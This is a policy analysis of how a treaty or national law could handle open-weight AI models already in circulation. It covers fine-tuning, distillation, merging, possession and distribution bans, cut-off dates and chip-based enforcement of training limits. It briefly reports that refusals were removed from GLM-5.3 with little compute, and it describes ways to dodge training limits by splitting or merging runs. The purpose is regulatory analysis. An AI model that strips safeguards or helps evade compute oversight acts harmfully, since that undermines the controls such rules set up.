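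Outsiders can improve a released model with even fewer resources if they only need it for a narrow purpose. Dettmers (2026), a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, describes a method for turning a model with 32 billion weights into a coding agent for one private codebase. It takes a couple of days on one chip, and the resulting model matches or beats the model it learned from on that code. Developing the method took a cluster of up to 96 chips, but later users don't have to repeat that work.

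Distillation matters for a ban mainly because it changes who can run a model. Even at 4 bits per weight, GLM-5.3 needs a server full of specialised chips. A distilled student model with 32 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at the same precision and runs on one good gaming card, which nobody could identify by its size or power use. The student will normally be worse than its teacher outside the subjects it was trained on.

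Distillation from a released model spreads ability to smaller machines without raising the best that open models can do, but distillation from a closed model could raise it. In their foreword, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee say that federal investigations found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect outputs from leading American models. If a treaty let people keep using existing closed models, those models would remain available to distill from, and open models could move closer to the best closed model even if nobody built a stronger one.

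### Scaffolds and longer inference

Some improvements don't change a model's weights. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) introduced a common scale for comparing them, the compute-equivalent gain. This is how many times more pre-training compute a model would have needed to perform as well without the improvement. If a model trained with *C* FLOP and then given a new tool matches a model trained with *C*′ FLOP that lacks the tool, the gain is *C*′/*C*.

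One of the survey's examples is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights that learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. Teaching it took about 0.1 percent as much compute as its pre-training. On one task it matched a model trained with 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, about 7 times the 1.5 × 10²² FLOP used to train its own base model. Across tasks, this multiple ranged from 1, meaning no benefit, to more than 20. Most of the enhancements in the survey improved performance more than a fivefold increase in pre-training compute would. These estimates are three years old, and they vary too much between tasks for a drafter to apply one to a whole model.

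Recent results confirm that the software around a model, its scaffold, affects performance. The most striking example is still the jump in GLM-5.3's ExploitBench score after Japan's AI safety institute changed the settings. Cursor's tests show smaller differences. GLM-5 scored 66.9 percent on SWE-bench Multilingual in Cursor's scaffold and 73.3 percent in Z.ai's, but on Terminal-Bench it scored 59.6 percent in Cursor's and 56.2 percent in Z.ai's. Training can also improve how a model works within its scaffold. Composer learned to summarize its own work when it ran out of space, and it made fewer errors that way than when a separate prompt asked for the summaries.

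The most direct way to turn extra computing into a better result is to let a model make repeated attempts. In 2024 Bradley Brown and colleagues at Stanford gave DeepSeek-Coder-V2, an open-weight model, a set of software problems to fix. It fixed 15.9 percent with one attempt at each problem and 56 percent with 250 attempts at each. The best system limited to a single attempt fixed 43 percent. The researchers counted a problem as fixed if any attempt passed hidden tests, and a person with a real problem may not have such tests.

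The number of attempts needed grows quickly as tasks get harder. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time needs 45 attempts for a 90 percent chance of success. A model that succeeds 0.5 percent of the time needs about 460, and for one that never succeeds, no number is enough. Repeated attempts therefore draw on the same hidden ability as reinforcement learning, so their gains can't simply be added together.

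People already run inference on the scale of a training run. *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* (Thomas, Müller and Karten, 2026) describes how more than 2,000 agents rewrote a coding tool over two weeks, using over 200 billion tokens from GLM-5.3. If GLM-5.3 uses 40 billion weights per token, as GLM-5 does, that is up to 1.6 × 10²² FLOP, about the same as the first stage of Prime Intellect's training run. The true figure is lower, because servers can reuse work on text they have already processed. The rewritten tool was faster, but the team didn't test how a single agent would have done.

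A scaffold around an open-weight model may also have contributed to the breaches at South Korean banks. The committee chairmen cite public reports that the attacker's tool ran on a DeepSeek model. If the reports are right, whoever built the tool got useful attacks from released weights, possibly without training anything.

### Comparing the routes

A drafter can reasonably assume that, soon after a model is released, outsiders will bring out most of what it can already do on any task that a program can grade. The smaller examples here took up to about 10²² FLOP. Composer 2.5 took more than a thousand times that and four months from the release of its base model, and its published gains are all in programming. Wider gains in new ability would probably need at least as much. AI research is the hardest case to judge because a program can easily grade parts of it, such as raising a small model's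 score.

Large training runs leave traces. A Moonshot statement quoted by Willison (2026) shows that Moonshot knew about Cursor's work on Composer 2 and that a hosting company, Fireworks AI, took part in it. But a large run can be spread across several places. Composer 2's training used chips in three regions, and after each step the software sent out only a few gigabytes of changes to the weights. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) trained a model by reinforcement learning on computers scattered around the world, although the model scored barely higher than its base model.

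| Route and example | Cost in FLOP | Measured gain | Kind of gain | Could outsiders detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning: Qwen2.5-32B on 1,000 examples | Up to 2.5 × 10¹⁹ | From 8 to 15 of 30 mathematics problems | Mostly existing ability | Hardly, at seven chip-hours |
| Short reinforcement learning: Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Up to 1.3 × 10²² | From 34.0 to 57.7 percent on office tasks | Unclear | Perhaps, if the chips are under monitoring |
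| Full post-training by outsiders: INTELLECT-3 | 1.6 × 10²² to 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 6 to 8 points above Z.ai's version in mathematics and programming | Mixed, partly copied from R1 | Probably, with 512 chips for two months |
| Continued pre-training and reinforcement learning: Composer 2.5 | About 1.7 × 10²⁵ or more | From 47.3 to 69.3 percent on Terminal-Bench | Existing and new | Yes, with access to data centres or hosting companies |
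| Merging with a search: three 7-billion-weight models | About 10¹⁹ | From 30.0 to 55.2 percent on Japanese mathematics | New combination of existing skills | Almost never, unless someone publishes the result |
| Distillation: R1 to Qwen2.5-32B | About 10²¹ | 72.6 percent, against 47.0 from reinforcement learning alone | New to the student, rarely beyond the teacher | Only if the teacher is a closed service that watches its users |
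| Better settings: GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench | None for training | From 0.61 to 8.34 of 16 points | Existing ability | No |
| Repeated attempts: DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 250 times one attempt | From 15.9 to 56 percent of repairs | Existing ability | Only through heavy use of chips |

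## Choosing a legal rule for models already in circulation

The ways of improving a released model that need the fewest resources leave almost no trace, so most people who hold a copy will be unsupervised. A legislature has four main ways to deal with released models. It can let people keep and use them but limit how much they may be altered. It can allow private copies but restrict hosting and sale. It can keep the models out of government and other sensitive work, or it can make possessing a copy an offence.

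### Allowing use but limiting alteration

Scher and colleagues think states can prevent large modifications of released models but not everyday use, so their draft treaty restricts further training but not possession or ordinary use. It counts any training of a model created before the treaty takes effect as post-training, and sets the limit for post-training at a tenth of the limit for new models.

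A treaty creates duties for states, so each state would need its own law to bind companies and individuals. Scher and colleagues cite the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, through which the US Congress applied that convention to American companies. A similar law on AI would make it a crime to run the forbidden training, and perhaps also a crime for a data centre to knowingly rent out the chips for it. A run large enough to break the limit needs many chips and usually several people, so prosecutors could use invoices, chip logs and staff testimony as evidence.

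Most lawful users would notice no difference. A hospital could keep its model and fine-tune it on its own records, and the treaty's technical body could authorise larger training runs for medical technology and other uses it considered safe. But Anysphere, whose Composer models took far more training than the draft allows, would have to stop training at that scale.

The rule leaves in place the models' current capabilities and any that better scaffolds bring out later. It also doesn't cover modifications that take little compute. The draft would not require anyone to report a run below 10²² FLOP, and Anthropic's staff needed less than that to remove GLM-5.3's refusals.

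EU law also distinguishes light from heavy alteration, but it attaches duties to heavy alteration rather than forbidding it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The law firm Freshfields explains that if the modifier cannot find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for others. Cursor says its training for Composer 2 used about three times as much compute as the base model, well over the threshold. Removing GLM-5.3's refusals used about a three-hundredth of the threshold amount, even when only GLM-5's pre-training is counted as the original compute.

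### Restricting hosting and sale

A law could instead let people keep their copies but forbid anyone to supply new ones. Developers and hosting sites would break it by keeping a listed model online, and ordinary people would break it by passing a copy on. Some people would do so without realising it. Torrent software uploads pieces of a file while it downloads the rest, so anyone who downloaded a model that way would also be distributing it.

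Investigators can easily prove public distribution by downloading the file and comparing it with a reference copy. It is much harder to prove that a private copy is illegal. If people may keep what they downloaded before the law took effect, a prosecutor has to show that the defendant downloaded the file afterwards. The date stored with the file does not prove this, because the owner can change it.

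The word "distribute" needs a careful definition. A hospital should be able to copy its model to a second server without asking permission, even if a cloud company owns the server. A drafter could exempt transfers within an organisation and transfers to contractors who run the model only on the organisation's behalf. The law would also have to cover services that let customers use a model without receiving the weights. Few people can run a model as large as Kimi K3 themselves, so a ban that covered only the weights would make little difference to most of its users.

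This rule would mainly disadvantage newcomers. Airbnb could keep using its customised Qwen models, but a competitor founded a year later could not lawfully obtain Qwen models. People who already had copies could still use and privately share them, and the failed attempts to withdraw LLaMA and WizardLM-2 suggest that many would.

The EU already has a power of this kind. Under *Article 93* of the AI Act, the European Commission may ask a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes these as measures for the most extreme case. If a provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make those binding instead.

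The Act defines the recall of an AI system as getting it back from those who deploy it, taking it out of service or disabling it. A company that runs a closed model can do this. Z.ai can delete its official page, but it cannot disable a copy on a drive in Lyon, and Article 93 gives the Commission no power over the drive's owner.

The Act places its heaviest duties on models with systemic risk, which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Providers of open-source models below that threshold are exempt from some of the transparency duties, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The estimate for GLM-5's pre-training is slightly below the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk on other grounds, so a low compute estimate would not necessarily exempt a dangerous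 model from the heaviest duties.

### American law on published weights

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it was rescinding the rule. The rule exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one. It also did not cover published weights, because the department judged that the benefits of open-weight models outweighed their risks for the time being. Reviving the rule unchanged would therefore not control published weights.

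That same January, Senator Josh Hawley proposed a much harsher rule. His *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would ban the import of AI technology or intellectual property "developed or produced in the People's Republic of China", starting 180 days after enactment. TechInformed (2025) reports that under the bill Americans could no longer download DeepSeek R1, and that violators could face up to 20 years in prison and fines of $1 million for individuals or $100 million for companies. The criminal penalties would apply only to wilful violations. The bill had no cosponsors when Inside Global Tech's *Senator Hawley Introduces Sweeping U.S.-China AI Decoupling Bill* (2025) described it.

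The import ban doesn't mention copies that people already have. The bill's opening definitions cover exports but don't explain what counts as an import, so it is unclear whether an American who downloads a Chinese model from a server in Virginia is importing it. The bill is equally unclear about an American company's heavily retrained version of a Chinese base model, such as Composer 2.

Any American ban on publishing weights would also have to comply with the First Amendment's protection of speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, challenged export rules that required him to get a licence before posting the source code of an encryption program. A federal appeals panel in California ruled for him in 1999. The court withdrew that opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. Another appeals court held in *Junger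 v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

The magazine *2600* made a similar argument when it appealed the order to stop posting DeCSS. In 2001 the appeal judges agreed that code can be speech but upheld the order because the law restricted what the program did, not any idea it expressed.

Weights look more like DeCSS than like Bernstein's program, because a programmer can learn an idea by reading source code but nobody can learn one by reading 753 billion numbers. Courts could still protect weights, and a government might struggle to justify punishing people for passing on a file that is already public. In *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989), the Supreme Court overturned a damages award against a newspaper that had printed a crime victim's name, which the police had released. A limit on training is easier to defend because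 it restricts what people do with chips and leaves them free to publish.

### Barring the models from government and sensitive work

A US Department of Homeland Security order, dated 24 July 2026 and published in October, requires federal civilian agencies to stop buying products from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and to remove them from their systems. Agencies can request exceptions, and the order does not apply to their national security systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026). Private companies and individuals may still use DeepSeek, as The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) points out.

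Procurement staff and contractors have to carry out the order, which does not make it a crime to use DeepSeek's models. A contractor that falsely certified its product as free of those models could face a claim for triple damages under the False Claims Act. A violation is easier to prove than in a criminal case, because an agency can require disclosure in the contract and can even demand access to the weights.

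The order also covers third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", but the scope of that phrase is unclear. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-3 contains no DeepSeek weights, but it was trained partly on R1's reasoning, so a cautious procurement officer might exclude it anyway.

The chairmen of the two House committees that investigated Chinese models want broader limits. Their report makes 12 recommendations, including, according to Smalley, a bar on Chinese models in federal contract work and in sensitive functions of critical infrastructure. The chairmen also want a standard for where models come from and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models and other components inside a product. One of them, John Moolenaar, has a bill that would ban the use of models from any foreign adversary in federal systems, according to the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based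 DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026).

In the foreword to the House Homeland Security Committee's report (2026), the chairmen compare the AI models with drones from the Chinese company DJI and network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Congress paid to remove the network equipment, but the government waited until December 2025 to restrict drones, and then restricted only new foreign-made drone models and components. Government agencies could remove the AI models they run now, which would cost more, or refuse only new versions.

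These recommendations address dependence on China and hidden flaws in Chinese software, which are different problems from superintelligence. A rule based on country of origin would not cover American models such as Llama and gpt-oss, and China would be unlikely to sign a treaty containing one. The chairmen also want the United States to build competitive open-weight models, which would make the models in circulation under a ban on superintelligence more capable. The bill of materials is more useful to a drafter because it would help inspectors find listed models in commercial products, whatever rule applied to those models.

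### Prohibiting possession

An earlier draft treaty, which Miotti helped to write, would cap training compute globally and goes much further than Scher and colleagues' draft. States would prohibit possessing and using systems above the cap, as well as developing and transferring them. The cap starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, and the draft makes no exception for existing models, so anyone who kept a copy of GLM-5 would be breaking the law. Anyone using a system trained with more than 10²¹ FLOP would have to show that they were following the required safeguards. Even the small, weak models that O'Brien and colleagues trained took about twenty times that much compute.

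The member states would review the thresholds every year. If they lowered the cap, a person could break the law by keeping a file that had been legal the year before. Any law based on this draft would need a grace period for people to delete their copies or apply for a licence.

If the law banned possession of models trained with more than a permitted amount of computation, prosecutors would have to prove which model a file contained, that the defendant knew it was there, and that its training had exceeded the limit. To prove the last point, they would have to rely on the developer's records or on outsiders' rough estimates. A published list of prohibited models would be easier to apply, and fairer to users who cannot check how Alibaba trained Qwen.

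Legislatures have made it a crime to possess other kinds of digital files. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the US Supreme Court held that a state could not punish a man for keeping obscene films at home. But in *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), it allowed states to punish possession of child sexual abuse images, partly because this reduces the demand that leads to abuse. Federal law requires prosecutors to show that the defendant knowingly had the images, and it offers a defence to someone who had fewer than three and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police.

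Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 also punishes possession of some information. Under section 58, a person can go to prison for up to 15 years for having a document likely to be useful to a terrorist. A reasonable excuse, such as journalism or academic research, is a defence. A law on AI models could adopt the same defence, along with the American rule that spares people who promptly delete or report what they find.

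Bans on possessing child abuse images are easier to enforce than a ban on possessing a model would be. Police often find the images because somebody shared them or because officers searched a suspect's devices for another reason. They would have no reason to look for a model that stays on an encrypted drive. The public also sees the two kinds of file differently, because open-weight models have many lawful uses and ordinary people have no legitimate use for child abuse images.

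A possession ban would lead companies to delete their copies, and police who found a listed model while investigating another crime could seize it and bring a charge. Hospitals, security firms and researchers would lose their models unless they obtained licences. The remaining copies would belong mostly to people willing to break the law and to foreign armed forces not subject to it.

A narrower offence could depend on what a model was made for. The Crime and Policing Bill, which the British government introduced in February 2025, contained an offence of possessing an image generator "made or adapted" to produce child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence would cover a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained for that purpose, but not an ordinary copy. A legislature could do the same for language models adapted to help make biological weapons, regardless of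 how much computing the adaptation took. Prosecutors would have to prove the purpose from the training data, the model's description or the maker's messages.

### The choice for widely copied models

For R1, GLM-5.2 and other models that thousands of people already have, the best choice seems to be a limit on further training combined with duties on hosts and sellers. Inspectors can find large clusters and commercial services, and the law would not criminalise people they cannot find. The narrow possession offence would cover dangerous alterations that take too little compute to fall under the training limit.

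This judgement depends on what the models can do. If an evaluation showed that one of them could cause a catastrophe merely by running, the case for stricter rules on possession and use would be much stronger, even if enforcement were patchy. A statute could allow for this by listing the models in an annex and letting an authority move a model to a stricter category after publishing the evidence.

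### Cut-off dates and the battleships of 1922

Any rule that treats old models more leniently than new ones needs a cut-off date and a test for what must have happened by then. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 two weeks before releasing its weights. If the cut-off date had fallen between the two events, GLM-5.3 would be old if the test was whether the model existed, but new if the test was whether the public could download it. Scher and colleagues count a model as old if somebody created it before the treaty took effect. Developers could then rush to finish models during the negotiations, and even models that no outsider had seen would get the more lenient treatment.

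Diplomats had a similar argument over battleships. At the Washington naval conference, which opened in November 1921, the United States proposed that the leading naval powers scrap the capital ships they were still building. It counted Japan's *Mutsu* among them. Japan had commissioned the ship a few weeks earlier, insisted that it was finished, and refused to give it up. In the end Japan kept the *Mutsu*, the United States completed two more ships of its own, and Britain built two new ones.

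Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for setting a limit below what states already have. The treaty named the ships to scrap, and the signatories got rid of dozens. They could do this because each ship was a single object that weighed many thousands of tons and had taken years to build. Other navies knew roughly where it was, and scrapping it left its owner with one ship fewer.

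A treaty could list AI models by name in the same way, but each name would refer to an unknown number of identical files. If a company deleted GLM-5.2 in front of inspectors, the inspectors would know only that one copy was gone. The company could have another copy on a drive elsewhere, or download a replacement. Chips are more like ships, because inspectors can count them, and Scher and colleagues cite the naval treaty's inventories of warships as a precedent for registering chip clusters.

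Exempting existing owners is also harder with model weights than with physical objects, because weights are easy to copy. Since May 1986, American law has barred private citizens from acquiring newly made machine guns, while letting them keep and trade those that were already lawfully registered. Each gun has a serial number and cannot be duplicated. A drafter who exempts "existing models" has to say whether this means only the copies that people held on the cut-off date, or also later copies of the same weights. Because nobody can reliably tell early copies from late ones, it makes more sense to exempt all copies of the weights and regulate the people who supply them.

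The date a model was made is easier to prove. On the cut-off day, an authority could publish the hashes of all the models it had listed and let anyone register others for free. A published hash shows a particular file existed by then. For civil purposes, the law could presume that any unregistered model was made after the cut-off, unless its owner showed otherwise.

### Merging two old models

Suppose two developers fine-tune the same base model before the cut-off date, one for mathematics and one for Japanese, and publish the results. A year after that date, somebody merges them into a model that has both skills. Nobody had the merged model when the law took effect, but all the training behind it was done before then. The rules described above lead to different answers about whether the merged model is legal.

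| Rule | Status of the merged model | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues' draft | Lawful to make and use | Which limit applies to further training |
| Cap on compute that covers possession | Lawful or prohibited, depending on how officials count | Whether the shared base counts once or twice |
| EU test for modifiers | Lawful, possibly with a provider's duties | Whether the second model's training counts as part of the modification |
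| Order on DeepSeek | Barred from civilian agencies if DeepSeek made either model | How an agency would find out |
| Ban on distributing listed files | Lawful to keep | Whether the list covers derivatives |

Scher and colleagues define a training run as a process that optimises a model's weights by "gradient-based or other search/learning methods". Simply averaging two sets of weights involves no search, so the merge is probably not a training run. An evolutionary search like Sakana AI's probably is one, but it takes so little computation that the draft would allow it without a report.

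If the merged model counts as new and its owner wants to train it further, the owner could argue that it has had no pre-training of its own and so falls under the limit for new models, which is ten times higher. The better reading is that its pre-training took place in the base model, so any further training is post-training. But the draft does not say so, and If Anyone Builds It's version of the same text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, has the same definitions.

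Merging could also help a developer avoid the post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP. The developer could make ten copies of an old model, train each on different material with 9 × 10²² FLOP, and merge the results. No single run would break the limit, but together they would use nine times the permitted amount. Merging usually loses part of what the separate copies learned, so the merged model would probably be worse than one trained in a single run of the same total size, but it could still be much better than one trained in a single lawful run. Inspectors would have to approve runs of this size and might notice the pattern, but the legal text should not depend on that.

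If a cap covers possession, whether a merged model is legal can depend on how many times its base model's training compute is counted. Suppose the cap is 10²⁴ FLOP, and the merged model combines two fine-tuned versions of a base model that took 9 × 10²³ FLOP to train. If each fine-tuning took 10²² FLOP, counting the base once gives a total of 9.2 × 10²³, which is under the cap, while counting it once for each parent gives 1.82 × 10²⁴, which is over. Counting it once is more sensible, because the base was only trained once.

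Three sentences would settle most of these cases:

> A derivative is any set of weights that a person has computed, wholly or partly, from another model's weights. Every restriction on a model also applies to its derivatives. Any training of a derivative of an existing model counts as post-training. The derivative's total includes all training since the cut-off date on it and on every model from which it descends, counting each run once.

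With this wording, the merged model for mathematics and Japanese is lawful wherever its parent models are lawful, and its total starts at zero. The developer with ten copies reaches 9 × 10²³ FLOP and breaks the limit. Copies that store the same weights with fewer bits follow the same rules as the original. People who publish derivatives should have to name the models they used. The law should punish users only for knowingly breaking the limit, since someone who downloads a merge of several earlier merges may not know how much training went into it.

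The definition leaves out distillation, which copies no weights. Adding "or from the outputs of another model" would make almost every new model a descendant of several old ones, because the web now contains so much text written by AI. A narrower addition could cover models whose developers deliberately collected a listed model's answers for training. That would include the version of Qwen that DeepSeek trained on R1's reasoning, and prosecutors could look for evidence in the developer's training data.

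## Enforcing limits on further training and on running the models

A government that limits further training has to find out who is training what. Inspecting a model's weights doesn't help, because the file doesn't record how much computation was used to train the model. Scher and colleagues therefore base enforcement on AI chips, which inspectors can count and monitor.

### From counting chips to approving a run

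The draft measures chips in H100-equivalents. One unit is the computing power of an Nvidia H100, or 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Chips that add up to more than 16 units form a covered cluster if they are in one place, have links between machines totalling more than 25 gigabits a second, or work on the same job over any network. Two standard servers with eight H100s each are within the limit, but a third in the same building would exceed it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory.

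States would have 120 days to register every covered cluster and bring it into a declared site. A large data centre could stay in place and remain privately owned. The owner of a small cluster might have to move the chips to a bigger site and use them remotely.

Anyone planning a training run above 10²² FLOP would have to report it in advance, with the code, the data and an estimate of the total computation. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing. They would check that it used only methods on an approved list, and the treaty's technical body could pause it if the model began to show worrying abilities.

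For a model created before the treaty, any further training counts as post-training, and states must forbid post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP. A company could fine-tune GLM-5.3 without telling anyone if the run stayed below 10²² FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²³ it would need the inspectors' approval, and above 10²³ a special exemption.

Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses that need further study. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* describes such limits as a gamble, because nobody knows how much computation it takes to train a superintelligence.

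### How long a forbidden run would take

The length of a training run is its total computation divided by the number of operations the chips perform each second. Sixteen H100s at full speed perform 16 × 990 × 10¹² = 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they reach 10²² FLOP in about 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days. In practice, 40 percent of full speed is more typical because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

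| Chips | To 10²² FLOP | To 10²³ FLOP | To 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 H100, full speed | 117 days | 3.2 years | 32 years |
| 16 H100s, full speed | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years |
| 16 H100s, 40 percent | 18 days | 183 days | 5 years |
| 100 H100s, full speed | 1.2 days | 12 days | 117 days |
| 10,000 H100s, full speed | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 28 hours |

Scher and colleagues also arrive at 7.3 days for 16 chips, but they assume 50 percent utilisation and 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast as 16-bit numbers.

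MIRI defends the thresholds by pointing out that 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit for new models, and that somebody might notice a run of such unprecedented length. But the limit for further training of a released model is 10²³ FLOP, which the same chips would reach in ten weeks to six months. Prime Intellect's work on INTELLECT-3 took two months, so a run of that length would not be remarkable.

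Memory limits small clusters too. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB of memory, and standard training methods need about 16 bytes per weight, so they can fully retrain a model of up to about 80 billion weights. GLM-5.2 is nine times that size. Low-rank adaptation would fit, but it is worse at teaching a model a lot of new material.

The limit of 10²³ FLOP is about a fortieth of the training compute MIRI gives for DeepSeek-R1, roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Renting the chips for a training run at the limit would cost about $140,000, assuming $2 per chip-hour and 40 percent utilisation. The next table shows how the draft would apply to known runs.

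| Run | FLOP | Status under the draft | Time on 16 H100s at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching Qwen2.5-32B from R1's answers | About 8 × 10²⁰ | No report | 14 hours |
| Removing GLM-5.3's refusals | Up to 8 × 10²¹ | No report | 6 days |
| Short reinforcement learning on Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Up to 1.3 × 10²² | May need approval | 9 days |
| INTELLECT-3 | 1.6 × 10²² to 2.7 × 10²⁴ | Needs approval, possibly forbidden | 12 days to 5 years |
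| Composer 2 | About 9 × 10²⁴ or more | Forbidden | 18 years |
| Composer 2.5 | About 1.7 × 10²⁵ or more | Forbidden | 34 years |

The limit would stop outside work on the scale of the Composer models, which is too large to hide on 16 chips. It would not stop people from removing safeguards or making a model better at one narrow task.

### Gaps in the definition of a training run

INTELLECT-3's status depends partly on which computation counts, because most of its machines only generated attempts during reinforcement learning and did not update the weights. The draft includes reinforcement learning in its definition of a training run, but it has no explicit rule on whether the operations used to generate attempts count towards the total. A developer would naturally argue that they don't. The definition should cover all computation that produces material for updating the weights, including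 the computation behind attempts the software later discards.

The same question arises when a developer has a model write training examples and then trains on them in a separate, short run. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) finds that the cost of running a fixed set of tests has been falling about 73-fold a year, so examples with long written reasoning are getting much cheaper to produce. A drafter could count the computation used to generate examples for a particular run and exempt text that the developer merely collected.

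A larger gap is that the draft's thresholds apply to each training run separately, with no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, list "compute structuring" among the problems that new training methods make worse. The term, borrowed from banking, means dividing a large job so that no part reaches a legal threshold. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and a customer who splits a deposit to avoid the report commits a crime even if the money was legally obtained. A law on training could likewise make it an offence to split a job to avoid a threshold.

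Prosecutors would then have to prove what the developer intended. Keeping a running total for each model and its descendants avoids this, but someone has to do the recording. Owners of listed models could keep a training log, which inspectors at a declared site would compare with the site's own records of chip use. For runs too small to need approval, the law could require developers to file a short notice if the run exceeds, say, 10²¹ FLOP, which is about 18 hours' work for 16 H100s. This would add paperwork for universities and hospitals, and people with hidden chips would ignore it, but it would stop a company from reaching a large total through many small, unrecorded runs.

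These gaps could be closed without renegotiating the treaty. Under the proposal by Scher and colleagues, the technical body could propose new definitions, which the United States or China could veto. In an emergency, the body's director-general could lower a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries accepted it.

Even if the definition covered merging, no limit on the size of a run would apply to it, because combining two models the size of GLM-5.3 takes less than a billionth of the 10²² FLOP that triggers a report. The law has to rely instead on the restrictions and training totals that a merged model inherits from its parent models, and hosting sites could ask for the parents' names when somebody uploads a merged model.

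The definition deliberately excludes prompting and scaffolds because they leave the weights unchanged. The rules on research are less clear. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues include better inference methods among the advances that a research ban would need to cover. Publishing a much better way to get answers out of an old model might therefore break the research rules, though using it would not break the training rules.

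Extra inference can make up for some missing training. Ruiloba Portilla compared models on GPQA Diamond, the set of graduate-level science questions. To score 70 percent, one group of models used 1.6 million tokens, while models trained with ten times as much computation needed only 111,300. The study estimates that models with a tenth of the training generally need about 25 times as much inference to match the others, although these two token counts differ by a factor of only 14. In every period the gains levelled off beyond a certain number of tokens, so extra inference can replace only a limited amount of training. The study didn't cover repeated attempts with a check on each answer, which can help a great deal in programming and hacking.

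Any wording that closed this gap would also ban ordinary use, so the practical response is to keep testing. Scher and colleagues expect the technical body to watch for new prompting methods that make an old model perform much better. The body could also retest the listed models every few months with the best scaffold then available.

### Finding the chips

Large data centres are easy to find because they show up in satellite images, they draw as much power as a town, and companies often announce them. In an appendix, Scher and colleagues expect states to have clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents under monitoring on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Clusters of 16 to 100 would take until the second year, although the treaty text allows only 120 days for all clusters. For a long time after signing, an unregistered cluster of a hundred H100s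 could break the post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP in about 12 days.

Two servers with eight H100s each draw about 20 kilowatts at most, too little to stand out on a satellite image or in a city's electricity use. Police would have to find clusters of this size through sales records, informers, undercover purchases and offers to buy old chips. MIRI concedes that a cluster of 16 H100s "probably isn't reliably monitorable". Another state could demand an inspection of a suspected site within 24 hours, but only if both the United States and China agreed. The draft allows at most 20 such inspections per country each year.

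Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk given before the draft came out, set the limit at eight H100-equivalents instead of the draft's 16. The draft allows the technical body to lower the limit to eight. A group just under the limit would then need twice as long for a forbidden run, but the police would also have to find smaller clusters.

People could also link several small groups of chips over the internet. This would be illegal because the definition of a covered cluster includes chips that work together over any network, but it would still have to be detected. The registration threshold makes such operations an obvious concern, and MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) addresses the problem.

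### Checking what a declared site is doing

The fastest place to break the limit is a legal data centre. A site with 10,000 H100s at 40 percent utilisation could complete a training run of 10²³ FLOP in seven hours, using about 1 percent of the computing it does in a month. Inspectors there have to distinguish training, which the treaty restricts, from running existing models, which it permits.

One method Scher describes in his talk is to limit the connections between groups of chips. If several groups train a model together, they have to keep exchanging changes to its weights. A full set of changes for GLM-5.2, at two bytes per weight, is 1,488 GB, and sending it over a link of 25 gigabits a second would take eight minutes after every step. Groups that only answer users' questions exchange hardly anything with one another, so the limit would slow training drastically and leave inference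 almost unaffected.

But a group can still train on its own. Scher's example was a group of 64 chips, and 64 H100s at full speed reach 10²³ FLOP in 18 days. Low-rank adaptation also requires chips to exchange far less data, because most of the weights never change. Limits on connections are therefore much better at preventing a huge new training run than at enforcing the cap on post-training. The method is still under study, and MIRI published a project on its weaknesses in July 2026.

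Another method is to have the operator declare every job and let inspectors repeat a random sample on chips they trust. If the results differ, the declaration was false. Suppose a site spends 1 percent of its chip time on a forbidden run and declares it as ordinary use. If inspectors repeat 300 equal pieces of work chosen at random, the chance that they miss every false one is 0.99 to the power 300, or about 5 percent. The method works only if the declarations account for all the chips' time, so inspectors would also need cameras and power readings to confirm that no chip was doing undeclared work.

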